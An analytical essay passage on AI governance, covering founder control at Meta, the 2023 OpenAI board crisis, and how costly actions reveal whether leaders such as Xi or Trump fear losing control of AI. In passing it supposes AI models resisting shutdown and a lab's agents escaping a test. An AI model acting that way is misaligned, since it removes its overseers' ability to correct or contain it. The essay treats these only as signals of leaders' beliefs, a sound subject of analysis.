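Some of the people who decide on AI answer to no government on most days. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta but holds about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. In September 2026, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Two months later, Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired to lead Meta's AI work, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Zuckerberg may agree, but if he does not, neither Wang nor the other shareholders can stop Meta's next release.

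A founder is still far from a personalist ruler. Zuckerberg has to obey courts and state laws, and an employee who disagrees with him can resign and tell the newspapers why. But a board that can dismiss its chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A government that wanted an effective check on such companies would need one that does not depend on people whose wealth rises with the company's value.

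### How well outsiders can know a leader's beliefs

Even people close to a ruler can misjudge him. Yuri Zhdanov attacked Lysenko in 1948 without knowing that Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side. Foreign analysts of Xi have much less information about him than Zhdanov had about Stalin. But Erdoğan's public remarks on interest rates did predict what he would do. A leader's words are a good guide to his actions when he keeps repeating a view that is unpopular with experts and that he gains little from stating.

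Almost any leader would be glad to say that AI should stay under human control, so the statement is weak evidence of what a leader believes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader seriously fears losing control of AI. If 90% of fearful leaders and 80% of unconcerned ones would make the statement, hearing it raises the observer's estimate to only 53%. Now suppose 30% of fearful leaders and 3% of unconcerned ones would block the release of a profitable model. Seeing a leader do so raises the estimate from 50% to 91%. Not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 42%, because most fearful leaders would not have done it either. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Xi's speeches and China's refusal to slow down both reveal less about his beliefs than they seem to.

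Some actions would help distinguish China's possible motives. If it limited only foreigners' access to its best models, the most likely reason would be fear of leaks. If it also kept those models out of its own ministries and armed forces until testers had checked whether they resist being shut down, the most likely reason would be fear of the models themselves. Rules on training and internal use would also suggest this fear, since they bring no diplomatic credit and don't protect the party from chatbots that express views it opposes. A large public budget for research on controlling advanced AI would be weaker evidence, because funding research is a smaller sacrifice than accepting a delay.

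The most informative sign would be how leaders treat people who bring bad news. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its own agents had escaped a test, and the researchers kept their jobs and published the details, other laboratories would learn that Xi wants to hear about such failures. For Trump, outsiders can watch whether he signs a law that costs American companies money, and whether his Justice Department keeps suing states that require incident reports. His statements don't predict his actions well, since he promised guardrails and rejected them within eleven days. His administration has been more consistent, favouring voluntary safeguards for developers.
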